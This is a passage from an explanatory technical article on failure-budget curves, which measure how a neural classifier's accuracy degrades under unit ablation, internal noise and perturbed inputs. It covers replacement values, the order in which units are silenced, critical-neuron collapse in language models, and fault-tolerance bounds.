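# Failure-budget curves for neural classifiers: ablation, internal noise and perturbed inputs

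## What is a failure-budget curve?

A failure-budget curve is a graph of a trained classifier's accuracy against the amount of damage done to it or its input. An experimenter can damage the network by silencing some of its units or adding random noise to their outputs, or can leave the network intact and alter the input. The budget is the amount of damage at which accuracy first drops below a stated threshold. "Failure budget" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term. Hardware engineers, cognitive psychologists, and people who compress or attack networks all draw such graphs, mostly under different names.

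### The classifier and its parts

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For an image classifier the input is a grid of pixel values. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 3,072 numbers. The network passes these numbers through a sequence of layers, and each layer consists of units. In a fully connected layer a unit is a single neuron. It multiplies each output $y_i$ of the previous layer by a weight $w_{ji}$, adds up the products and a constant $b_j$, and applies a simple nonlinear function $\varphi$:

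$$y_j = \varphi\Big(\sum_i w_{ji}\,y_i + b_j\Big)$$

The result is the unit's activation. Activations change with each input, while the weights are fixed after training. In a convolutional layer, one small set of weights is applied across the whole image to produce a grid of activations called a feature map. Each entire feature map counts as one unit, following the convention in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018).

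The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If an image of a cat gets 7.1 for "cat", 5.6 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 1.5. If the image showed a dog instead, with the same scores, the margin would be −1.5 and the prediction would be wrong. Every kind of damage causes errors by shifting the scores, and the prediction becomes wrong when the margin falls below zero.

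Accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. With $K$ equally common classes, random guessing has an expected accuracy of $1/K$. This chance level is 10% for ten classes and 0.1% for the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large image collection.

### Three kinds of damage

Ablation, or silencing, holds a unit's activation at a value that does not depend on the current input. The value is usually zero, but the result depends on that choice and on the order in which units are ablated. The rest of the network runs as before, without retraining.

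Internal noise leaves every unit working but makes its output unreliable. *Walking Noise* (Borras, Klein and Fröning, 2022) was motivated by analog chips, which save energy by computing with physical quantities such as currents but lose precision as a result. Its experiments either add a random number with mean zero to each activation or multiply each activation by a random number with mean one. The standard deviation $\sigma$ of those numbers is the amount of damage.

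An input perturbation replaces the image $x$ with $x+\delta$ and leaves the network unchanged. The change $\delta$ may be random, like the noise from a poor camera sensor. If an attacker computes $\delta$ to cause a wrong answer, the altered image is called an adversarial example.

All three kinds of damage have an average-case and a worst-case form. Average-case damage is random or occurs naturally. Because random draws differ, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, recommend damaging a network many times at each level and taking the mean. The choice between mean and median also matters. Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Ares*, randomly flipped stored bits at a rate of one in a thousand in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Over 100 fault patterns, the mean error was 12.2% but the median was only 6.8%, because a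 few patterns caused much of the error.

Worst-case damage is the most harmful choice of a given size, and somebody has to search for it or prove a limit on it. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, took the second course. They asked how many neurons can crash (output zero) before a network with one hidden layer and a single numerical output strays too far from its target. Suppose the intact network stays within $\epsilon'$ of the target and the user will accept an error of $\epsilon$. Each activation lies between 0 and 1, so one crash shifts the output by at most the largest output weight $w_m$, and the network survives any set of up to

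$$N_{\text{fail}} \le \frac{\epsilon-\epsilon'}{w_m}$$

crashes. With an intact error of 0.02, a permitted error of 0.10 and a largest weight of 0.01, the network can lose eight neurons, whichever eight they are. The worst case is an adversary who kills the neurons with the largest weights, on an input that drives those same neurons close to 1. Random crashes will usually do less harm, so an average-case budget for the same network would be larger. The advice in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021), which addresses the US Department of Defense, is to report both cases, even where an attacker is unlikely, because the worst case may expose weaknesses that random tests miss.

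### How large is a change to an image?

Silenced units are easy to count. A change to an image consists of thousands of small numbers, and a norm is a rule for turning them into one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use four:

- $\ell_0$ is the number of entries that changed at all.
- $\ell_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes.
- $\ell_2$ is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
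- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any single entry.

The choice of norm can reverse which of two changes counts as larger, so an input budget means little unless its norm is stated. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 gives a change with an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.03, an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.66 and an $\ell_0$ size of 3,072. Changing just one entry from 0 to 1 has size 1 in all three norms. This second change is about 33 times as large as the first by $\ell_\infty$, but smaller by $\ell_2$ and far smaller by $\ell_0$. The difference matters in practice because, as Scionis and colleagues point out, a model that withstands faint changes spread over the whole image may be much weaker against drastic changes to a few entries.

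### The curve, the budget and the area

Write $A(d)$ for the accuracy at damage $d$. The budget for a threshold $\tau$ is the smallest amount of damage that takes accuracy below it, and the area under the curve is the average height of the curve over the range of damage from 0 to $D$:

$$B(\tau)=\inf\{d : A(d)<\tau\}, \qquad \text{area}=\frac{1}{D}\int_0^D A(d)\,\mathrm{d}d$$

An invented ten-class classifier will show how the numbers come out. Someone silences its units in random order, repeats this with many orders, and averages:

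| Units silenced | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 92% | 90% | 78% | 46% | 18% | 10% |

We can estimate the budget by joining the points with straight lines. If a loss of five percentage points counts as failure, the threshold is 87%. Accuracy falls from 90% to 78% between 20% and 40% of units, so it reaches 87% a quarter of the way along, and the budget is 25% of units. If failure means falling halfway to chance, the threshold is (92 + 10)/2 = 51%, and the same calculation between 40% and 60% of units gives a budget of about 57%. A similar-sounding criterion, falling to half the clean accuracy, gives a threshold of 46% and a budget of 60%.

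Averaging the accuracies at the two ends of each stretch, then averaging the five results, gives an area of 56.6%. This is a mean accuracy, and it is only by coincidence that it is close to the 57% above, which is a share of units.

So the same network has a budget of 25% or 57%, depending on what counts as failure. In real measurements the gap can be far wider. Reagen and colleagues marked the highest rate of flipped bits at which a layer lost 0, 1, 5 and 10% of accuracy. For whole networks, they found that accuracy stayed almost level and then collapsed, and that the first loss consistently appeared at a rate orders of magnitude below the one at which the collapse began. A reported budget should therefore include its threshold, and preferably the curve as well.

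The accuracy at which the curve ends depends on the type of damage. When every unit is silenced, the class scores no longer depend on the image, so the network gives every image the same answer and its accuracy falls to chance. This is why the invented curve stops at 10%. An attack can push accuracy below chance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, says the horizontal axis should extend until the attack succeeds on every input and accuracy reaches 0%. "Halfway to chance" is therefore a natural threshold for silenced units but an odd one for attacks.

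Worst-case input curves also have a simpler construction, because every image has a breaking point of its own. Let $\|\delta^\star(x)\|$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify image $x$, with zero for images it already gets wrong. The height of the curve at size $\varepsilon$ is the share of the $n$ test images whose breaking point lies further out:

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\mathbb{1}\big[\|\delta^\star(x)\|>\varepsilon\big]$$

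The integral of this curve, taken to zero accuracy and not divided by the range, is the mean breaking distance. Silencing ends at 100% of units, but noise strength and input perturbation size have no maximum, so anyone who reports an area has to give the upper limit of the integral.

The terms vary with the kind of damage. For ablation, Morcos and colleagues use "cumulative ablation curve", and *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) also uses the term cumulative ablation. For inputs, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed "robustness curves" to replace accuracy at one chosen perturbation size. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) calls the same graph a "robustness evaluation curve", and Scionis and colleagues call it a "robustness-perturbation curve". For internal noise, Borras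 and colleagues call the halfway budget the "midpoint noise level". *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) defines this as the standard deviation at which accuracy is midway between clean performance and random guessing. In the literature on attacks, a "perturbation budget" is the amount of change that the evaluator permits in advance, so it can be any point on the horizontal axis, whereas a failure budget is the point where the classifier drops below the threshold.

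### Where the practice comes from

The oldest source of the idea is the hope that computers built like brains would share the brain's tolerance for dying cells. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, review the early work, whose findings conflicted. One study found that a Hopfield network, an early model of memory, could bear losses of up to 40%, while others reported that tolerance was far from automatic and depended on how the network was trained. Kulakov and colleagues also describe the basic method, which is to inject faults at random, repeat, and plot reliability against the number of faults. They give a good reason for drawing the whole curve instead of testing units one by one: the effects of single faults do not add up, and a network that has absorbed several may fail abruptly at the next. Engineers still work on the problem, now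 mostly for faulty memory and chips. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023) reviews 220 articles published between January 2019 and March 2024.

Psychologists arrived at the same procedure by studying brain injury. In work that first appeared as a technical report in 1989, Hinton and Shallice trained a small network to read words and then damaged it. Its errors resembled those of patients with acquired dyslexia. According to Guest and colleagues, Hinton and Shallice cut connections, removed units and added noise to activations. Removing units and adding noise are the internal forms of damage defined above. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) credit experimental neuroscience for their approach and note that neuroscientists cannot delete cells as precisely as an artificial network allows.

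Pruning supplied a third version, with the opposite aim of removing as much as possible without harm. Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1989, estimates how much deleting each weight would worsen the training objective, then deletes the weights with the least effect. Pruning normally ends with retraining, as *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) outlines, and a curve drawn after retraining measures what a network can relearn as well as what it can do without. Some pruning studies skip that step, and their graphs are failure-budget curves, though they don't use the name. *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) plots test error against the number of neurons removed, so a flatter curve is better. *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon* (2017) reports accuracy after every hundred weights removed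 from the first layer of a digit classifier. Random removal did little harm until about 30% of the weights were gone. When the paper's own method chose the least important weights, accuracy held until about 96% were gone.

Retraining does not always restore a network's accuracy. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), two standard CIFAR-10 classifiers fell to about 10% accuracy, which is chance, after losing the neurons in the top tenth by absolute weight. Twenty more rounds of training did not restore their accuracy, though they did recover from the loss of any other weight band.

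Research on adversarial examples came last and moved the damage from the network to its input.

### Faults inside and outside the network

The engineers treated fault tolerance and robustness to noisy inputs as separate subjects. Kulakov and colleagues call it a "common misunderstanding" to confuse the two, since fault tolerance concerns broken connections and inaccurate neurons. In *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018) proposed treating them together, with silenced neurons as internal faults and adversarial examples as external ones, and argued that a safety-critical system should degrade gradually under either. They suggest that modern networks may have some built-in tolerance to internal faults but have yet to show convincing tolerance to external ones. Their curves, which track information as well as accuracy, cannot establish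 that contrast because they cover only external faults.

There are decent reasons to compare internal damage with input perturbations. A change to the image becomes a change to the activations after the first layer, so from there on both kinds of damage affect the same quantities and can reduce the same margins. If spare capacity protects a network against lost units, it might also protect it against altered pixels. An ablation curve only requires running the damaged network on a test set, while worst-case input curves for large modern classifiers are, according to *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020), computationally very intensive, because each image needs a strong attack to find the smallest perturbation that changes its classification. If ablation curves predicted worst-case input curves, they could save that computation.

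The curves alone can't show which of two failure budgets is larger, because their axes measure different quantities. Suppose the invented classifier loses five points of accuracy when 25% of its units are silenced, and also when an attacker may shift every pixel value by up to 0.01. The 25% is a share of units, tested with random draws, while the 0.01 is a distance between images, tested by searching for the worst case.

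## What counts as silencing a unit, and which units go first?

The hypothetical ten-class classifier lost five points of accuracy when the experimenter silenced a quarter of its units. That budget would have been different if the experimenter had damaged other layers, replaced the missing activations with another value, or silenced the most important units first. Researchers differ on these choices, and some of the differences can change a budget more than a hundredfold.

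### The procedure

An ablation curve takes seven steps, and Morcos and colleagues made a definite choice at each.

1. Choose the layers to damage. Morcos and colleagues silenced units in every layer of a small digit classifier, but only in the last three layers of their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. The horizontal axis then counts only the units in those layers. The CIFAR-10 network had 2,816 feature maps, with 1,536 of them in the last three layers, so silencing "half the units" removed 27% of the whole network's.
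2. Define the unit (a neuron or a whole feature map) and silence it by overriding its activation. Changing the weights can have a different effect. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero still outputs the constant $\varphi(b_j)$, which may not be zero.
3. Choose the replacement value. Theirs was zero.
4. Put the units in an order, either random or with the most harmful losses first. Theirs was random.
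5. Silence the first few units on the list, then add the next few while keeping the earlier ones silent, and carry on to the end. Nobody retrains the network along the way.
6. Measure accuracy at each stage on the same images. Test images are the natural choice, but Morcos and colleagues used training images for networks that had learned randomly shuffled labels, since such networks cannot generalise.
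7. Repeat with new orders, and with networks trained afresh. New orders show how much the luck of the draw matters within one network, while new training runs show how much two networks of the same design differ. For one comparison of training methods, Morcos and colleagues drew ten orders for each of four trained networks per method.

### What a silenced unit outputs

A silenced unit still sends a number to the next layer. If unit $i$ outputs the constant $a$ for every image, neuron $j$ in a fully connected next layer computes

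$$y_j=\varphi\Big(\sum_{k\neq i} w_{jk}\,y_k+\big(b_j+w_{ji}\,a\big)\Big)$$

The constant $a$ merges with $b_j$, the neuron's bias. Silencing a unit at zero therefore deletes it, and silencing it at any other value also shifts the biases of the next layer. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) use the same fact in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* to make language models smaller. They either remove a component entirely or replace it with a fixed bias equal to its mean output.

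No constant replacement for a unit's output has a smaller average squared error than the mean, but replacing the output with zero can still preserve more accuracy. Suppose a unit outputs 0 for 80% of images and 5 for the other 20%, so that its mean is 1. Replacing the output with zero changes nothing for the 80% and causes an error of 5 for the rest, so the average squared error is 0.2 × 25 = 5. Replacing it with the mean causes an error of 1 for the 80% and 4 for the rest, so the average squared error is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4. The mean therefore changes the unit's output for every image, while zero changes it for only one image in five, but by a larger amount. Which replacement reduces accuracy more depends on the later layers and on the margins.

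In CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that setting a unit's output to zero did significantly less damage than setting it to its mean, even though they calculated the mean separately for each position in a feature map. They did not test why. A plausible reason is that their networks use rectified units, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. Zero is then an ordinary output for a unit, and the unit's mean may be one it hardly ever produces.

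Where activations spread evenly around zero, the mean and zero nearly coincide and the choice should matter less. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, tested this kind of unit in a vision transformer, an image classifier that divides the picture into patches and passes information between them by a mechanism called attention, and in three language models. They silenced attention neurons in random order, in steps of 10%, with three random seeds. Besides zero and the mean they tried the "peak", meaning the value that a unit takes most often, and resampling, which copies the unit's activation from a different input. These are the accuracies for the vision transformer and for RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words:

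| Replacement value | Vision transformer, half silenced | RoBERTa, half silenced | RoBERTa, 90% silenced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (intact network) | 80.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Zero | 48.7% | 48.7% | 11.2% |
| Mean | 48.7% | 51.1% | 10.5% |
| Peak | 47.7% | 52.6% | 6.4% |
| Resampled | 39.3% | 16.1–24.8% | 2.3–7.6% |

In the vision transformer, the results for zero, mean and peak differed by less than the variation between seeds (2.5 to 5.4 points). In RoBERTa, the peak did best at 50% and worst of the three constants at 90%, so the best choice can change along a single curve. Resampling did much more harm in most cases, but this version was harsh. For the vision transformer, Pochinkov and colleagues took replacement activations from images of random pixels, which are nothing like the photographs the network had learned to classify.

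### Lost information and misleading information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain these differences by separating two ways a replacement value can hurt performance. The first is deletion, which removes the information about the input that the unit's activation carried. The second, which they call "spoofing", occurs when the replacement value carries false information about the input. For example, a unit that responds to fur might be silenced by fixing it at its activation for a photograph of a cat. If the network then receives a picture of a truck, its later layers get signals for both wheels and fur. They may process the truck as though it were a cat, or they may produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training, with unpredictable results.

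Only deletion measures how much the network relied on the unit. Li and Janson therefore look for the constant that does the least harm. Write $M(x)$ for the intact network's output, $M_a(x)$ for its output when the silenced component is held at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for a loss that measures how far the second is from the first. Optimal ablation uses

$$a^\star=\arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\,M(x)\big)\big]$$

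Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss when a component's activation is replaced with the constant $a$, and let $a^\star$ be the constant that minimizes it. No replacement that is independent of the input can have an expected loss below $g(a^\star)$. Zero replacement gives an expected loss of $g(0)$, and mean replacement gives $g$ at the mean activation. Resampling draws $a$ at random from the component's values on other inputs, so its expected loss is an average of $g$ over those values, which cannot be lower than the minimum. All these methods delete everything the component conveyed about the current input, so any loss beyond $g(a^\star)$ must come from misleading values. Adding noise to an activation falls outside this argument because some of the original signal survives.

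The excess can be large. Li and Janson measured it in GPT-2-small, a 2019 language model, on sentences where the model has to name the correct one of two people. They silenced whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, one at a time. For the median component, the loss with the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss with zero, 33.0% of the loss with the mean and 17.7% of the loss with resampling. So about eight-ninths of the apparent harm from zero replacement was an effect of the zero itself. The mean did less harm than zero here, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. Even the optimal constant does not completely remove misleading information, since every value a component could take may carry a weak signal.

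An ablation curve with optimal constants would measure lost information better than one with zeros, but it takes a lot of computation. The best constant for one unit depends on which others are silent, so the experimenter has to find new constants at every point of the curve. Li and Janson find them by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Testing ten silencing orders at ten damage levels each would take a hundred such optimisations.

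The equation for $y_j$ above shows that choosing constants for hundreds of silenced units amounts to adjusting the biases of the next layer, which is a mild form of retraining. The curve would then partly measure how well the surviving units can manage after that adjustment. Zero is the realistic value for a chip with dead neurons, so the misleading signals it causes belong in the measurement, but they are an error if the question is what information the network needs.

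### Random orders and targeted orders

At each level of damage, many different sets of units could be silent. A random order picks one set per level, so ten orders give ten samples per level. The mean accuracy over many random orders estimates the mean over all the sets. Because accuracy lies between 0 and 1, a modest number of samples can estimate its mean fairly well.

A worst-case budget is the size of the smallest set of units whose loss takes accuracy below the threshold. Random sampling is a poor way to find that set. If five particular units out of 1,000 are fatal together, a random choice of 100 units will contain all five about once in 110,000 draws. A targeted order silences units from a list meant to put the most damaging units first. If the network fails after the first five, those five are enough, but two other units might also have been enough. A targeted order therefore gives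 an upper bound on the size of the smallest fatal set, and a better list can only lower that bound.

Checking every set would settle the matter, but there are too many. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, imagine a chip of 150 neurons on a satellite that may lose 50 of them to radiation over ten years. There are

$$\binom{150}{50}\approx 2\times10^{40}$$

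ways to lose 50, and an exhaustive test would run each damaged network on every possible input. They did carry out an exhaustive test on a digit classifier with 48 neurons in a single layer. Silencing every set of up to five neurons, on 60,000 images, took around $10^{11}$ runs and about two months. They estimated that sets of eight would need more than four months even on a hundred processor cores.

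A shortcut that works for every network is unlikely to exist either. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* that even calculating the average output error under random crashes, to within a fixed tolerance, is NP-hard. No known method solves all large cases of an NP-hard problem quickly.

### How to rank the units

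The simplest way to rank units is to silence each one alone, record the loss of accuracy, and restore the unit before silencing the next. This takes 1,000 passes over the test images for a network with 1,000 units.

A gradient ranking is far cheaper. The gradient $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial y_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes as unit $i$'s activation changes, and a single backward pass through the network delivers it for every unit. Replacing the activation $y_i$ with zero should then change the loss by roughly

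$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_i\approx -\,y_i\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}$$

The approximation is good for small changes, but silencing an active unit is often a large change. Li and Janson argue that gradient measures in general have this problem because these measures describe the network's behaviour close to its current state, and so can misjudge a component's importance in a strongly nonlinear network.

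Greedy search tests all the remaining units again after each removal and silences the one whose loss now does the most harm. This accounts for the units already silenced, but it needs a lot of computation. Choosing the first 100 of 1,000 units this way takes 1,000 + 999 + … + 901 = 95,050 passes over the test images.

García-Carrasco and colleagues use a shorter procedure for the opposite purpose, to find which components a language model can do without. They go through the components once, from the last layer to the first, silencing each in turn. They leave a component out permanently if silencing it moves the model's predictions only slightly further from the original ones. Earlier removals stay in place during each test. A list of removable components also gives a lower bound on how much the model can lose when the parts are chosen carefully. The pruning result gives the same kind of bound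 for a digit classifier, which kept its accuracy until about 96% of its first-layer weights were removed.

Rankings also depend on the replacement value. For GPT-2-small, Li and Janson compared their importance scores with those from a method that replaces each activation with one from a closely matched sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for the optimal constant and 0.590 for zero. Using zeros could therefore noticeably change the order in which a "targeted" experiment silences units in the same network.

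A more serious weakness of ranking units by their individual effects is that it misses redundancy. Suppose units A and B both detect cats and either is enough, while unit C makes a small contribution of its own. Silencing A or B alone doesn't change accuracy, silencing C lowers it by one point, and silencing A and B together lowers it by thirty. The ranking therefore puts C at the top and A and B at the bottom, next to units that do nothing. Gradients have the same weakness because they also describe a change to one unit while all the others are intact. Even greedy search silences C first, and it ranks B highly only if A has already been silenced.

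Some training methods may encourage this arrangement. Dropout silences a random fraction of units at each training step, and Morcos and colleagues point out that a network could adapt by copying the information in one unit to several others. It would then withstand losing up to about the fraction of units silenced in training, but losing every copy would still do serious damage.

### Language models that fail after losing a few neurons

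Language models provide the most striking evidence on targeted orders. A language model is a classifier with very many classes, since at each step it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The usual measure of its performance is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives to the actual next word. Lower perplexity is better, and a uniform guess among ten words has a perplexity of 10.

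Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for small fatal sets of neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They took one 30-token passage from Wikipedia, added random noise to its numerical representation 100 times, and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed. Then they set neurons to zero one after another, starting from the top of the ranking, until perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold. The neurons they found were mostly in the final stage of the feed-forward blocks, in layers close to the model's input or output.

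Silencing three of Qwen2.5-72B's neurons, out of more than 1.1 billion by the paper's count, was enough to make the model collapse. Its perplexity on a larger set of Wikipedia text rose from about 10 to 22,400, and its score fell to zero on seven benchmarks in subjects from mathematics to programming. The perplexity rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude that the abstract mentions in connection with this model is actually the figure for the much smaller Gemma-7B. Across the 21 models, the number of neurons needed ranged from 3 to 45, with no clear relation to model size. Qwen2.5-32B needed 45, and its perplexity rose only from 7.4 to 101, so "collapse" in these results can mean anything from a poor model to one that produces nothing usable.

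Two of the smaller models supply a clean example of units that back each other up. Qin and colleagues found four critical neurons in each and silenced every combination of them:

| Critical neurons silenced | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
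| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Silencing any one of the four neurons raises the smaller model's perplexity by no more than about 3%, so testing neurons one at a time would give little warning of the effect of silencing all four. The table supports only the claim that no part of this set is fatal. It doesn't rule out a fatal pair elsewhere in the model, so it doesn't establish Qin and colleagues' conclusion that their method finds the minimal set.

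Their comparison of rankings shows how far off an upper bound can be. In three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters, silencing up to 1,000 neurons at random, in order of activation size, or in order of gradient size raised perplexity only modestly. Silencing between three and seven neurons was enough to ruin these models, but an experimenter with only the gradient ranking might have concluded that the models could lose 1,000 well-chosen neurons.

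Setting the critical neurons to zero may itself cause part of the collapse. If these neurons normally carry large, steady values, zeroing them would give the later layers a signal that never occurred in training. Part of the collapse would then come from that unfamiliar signal rather than from lost information. Qin and colleagues got the same results at three levels of numerical precision, which makes rounding errors an unlikely cause but doesn't rule this out. Setting the same neurons to their mean values or to optimal constants would test it directly.

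Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, tried something similar with two models that describe images in words. They first silenced neurons in an early stage of the feed-forward blocks. LLaVA-1.5-7b collapsed after losing five neurons, the same five for all ten kinds of object pictured. For InstructBLIP-vicuna-7b, the number depended on the object. It was lowest for cars, at 1,200, and was 10,600 for trains. When they silenced neurons in the final stage of the blocks, LLaVA collapsed after losing four and InstructBLIP after losing between 1,000 and 14,400. Silencing equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect on both models.

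Lu and colleagues searched the two models in different ways, so the 240-fold difference between the results can't be read as a difference in toughness alone. They ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size, and InstructBLIP's by activation size multiplied by gradient size, which is the gradient estimate given earlier without its sign. They silenced LLaVA's neurons one by one and InstructBLIP's in batches of 100. They counted a model as collapsed when perplexity rose tenfold in a single step and the score for the match between image and description, computed by a separate model called CLIP, fell to 22 or less. Because a step was one neuron for LLaVA and 100 for InstructBLIP, the tenfold rise was a different test for each model.

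With pictures of cars, LLaVA's perplexity rose from 2.3 to about 8,600 and it stopped producing words, while InstructBLIP's rose only from 2.0 to 76. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the set of neurons their method finds is sufficient but may not be minimal. A better ranking might well reveal a few fatal neurons in InstructBLIP, as the noise ranking did in models where the gradient ranking had revealed none.

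In the same study, Lu and colleagues also silenced neurons in LLaVA's vision encoder, which processes the image before the language model takes over. They had to silence at least 17,500 neurons, or 17%, before the descriptions stopped matching the pictures. Perplexity rose no more than about fourfold, and the model still wrote fluently, but it described the wrong thing. LLaVA's failure budget is therefore five neurons or 17,500, depending on which layers are damaged and on whether failure means broken language or a wrong description.

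### Guarantees about crashed neurons

A mathematical bound can do what a search cannot, because it covers every set of a given size at once. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bound for one hidden layer, the error allowance $\epsilon-\epsilon'$ divided by the largest output weight, came to eight crashes for an allowance of 0.08. El Mhamdi and colleagues add a version for random crashes that uses the average size of the weights, $w_{av}$, in place of the largest:

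$$N_{\text{fail}}\le\frac{\epsilon-\epsilon'}{C\,w_{av}}$$

Here $C$ is the largest output that a neuron can have. If $C$ is 1 and the average weight is 0.002, the same allowance of 0.08 permits 40 crashes. This guarantee is weaker than the one for eight crashes, which holds for any eight neurons and any input. With 40 crashes, the error stays within the limit only on average, over all sets of 40 neurons and over the inputs, so some sets may still be ruinous.

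In deeper networks the effect of a crash passes through every later layer, and the bound has to allow for amplification on the way. Suppose that $f_k$ of the $N_k$ neurons in layer $k$ have crashed, that the largest weight into the layer is $w_k$, and that the activation function has a steepest slope of $K$. The layer can then amplify an error from earlier layers by a factor of at most $\alpha_k = K\,w_k\,(N_k-f_k)$. If $C_l$ is the largest output of a neuron in layer $l$, and the network has $L$ hidden layers followed by output weights no larger than $w_{L+1}$, the output error due to crashes is at most

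$$w_{L+1}\sum_{l=1}^{L} f_l\,C_l\;\alpha_{l+1}\,\alpha_{l+2}\cdots\alpha_L$$

The formula uses only the network's weights and layout, so it requires no test images. Its weakness is the product at the end, which can grow quickly with depth. A later layer with 100 working neurons, a largest incoming weight of 0.1 and a slope of 1 multiplies the bound by ten, and three such layers multiply it by a thousand.

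Errors in real networks are rarely as large as the bound. The error would reach the bound only if every weight were as large as the largest one, all the contributions pushed in the same direction, every crashed neuron were at its maximum output, and every later neuron were at its steepest slope. In practice, positive and negative contributions partly cancel. El Mhamdi and colleagues tested every possible crash in small random networks of four layers with four neurons each. With rectified units, the largest error over all inputs was typically about a hundred times the error on an average input, even when they chose the worst set of crashes for each input. A guarantee for every input has to cover that largest error.

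The guarantee also applies to the numerical output, so reaching the predicted class takes another step. If crashes can move each class score by at most $e$, the correct class's score may fall by $e$ while the next-highest score rises by $e$, so the prediction is safe whenever the margin is more than $2e$. For the cat image with a margin of 1.5, the bound on each score would have to be below 0.75. Repeating this for every test image gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy at each level of damage, which is a lower bound on the true worst-case curve. A targeted order gives an upper bound, but for networks of any depth the gap between the two bounds can be huge.

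To avoid the exponential growth, El-Mhamdi and colleagues replaced the worst-case guarantee with a probabilistic one in 2019. If each neuron crashes independently with a small probability $p$, the extra loss reaches $\epsilon$ with a probability of at most $\delta$. They use two extreme networks to show that extra neurons help only if the computation is spread across them. One network averages $n$ inputs that all equal 1, and the variance of its output under crashes is about $p/n$. The other relies on a single input, and its variance is about $p$ however many spare units it has.

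By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a quantity differs from its mean by $t$ or more is at most its variance divided by $t^2$. With $n$ = 1,000 and $p$ = 0.001, the averaging network's output has a variance of about one in a million, so the probability that it differs from its mean by 0.01 or more is at most 1%. This bound is very loose. A difference that large requires at least 11 crashes when the expected number is one, and the actual probability is about one in a hundred million.

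The assumptions are also restrictive. The crash rate should be no higher than about one in a thousand, each layer should have at least a hundred or so neurons, neighbouring neurons should compute similar things, and the activation function should be smooth, so the analysis does not apply directly to rectified units. Most of an ablation curve covers far more damage, with a tenth or half of the units silenced. Independent crashes also have almost no chance of hitting the three neurons whose loss ruins a language model.

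Loose bounds can still be useful for comparing networks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained small digit classifiers with different amounts of dropout and tested whether various formulas could rank them correctly. Ranking by the variance from their new formula got only 3.6% of the pairs wrong, even though the crash rate in the damaged layer was 5%, well outside the range the theory assumes. Estimates from the older bound, which grows exponentially with depth, got 25% to 32% of the pairs wrong, and the new formula's estimate of the mean error got 41% wrong.

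## What does an ablation budget say about generalisation and internal structure?

Researchers have drawn two broader conclusions from ablation curves. The first is that a network that stays accurate under heavy ablation has learned real patterns instead of memorising its training images, and so should generalise, meaning that it does well on images outside its training set. The second is that a network with a large ablation budget spreads its information over many units or keeps several copies of it. The evidence for the first conclusion is decent in small networks, with one clear exception, but the second needs evidence beyond an ablation curve.

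### Networks that memorise

A network can reach almost perfect accuracy on training images whose labels have been shuffled, so that a picture of a frog may be labelled "truck", but only by memorising the images one by one. Morcos and colleagues used shuffled labels to train networks that cannot generalise. They expected these networks to be fragile, because storing a separate answer for every image takes more capacity than storing a rule. More of the units should then carry something the output depends on, so removing a random unit is more likely to reduce accuracy.

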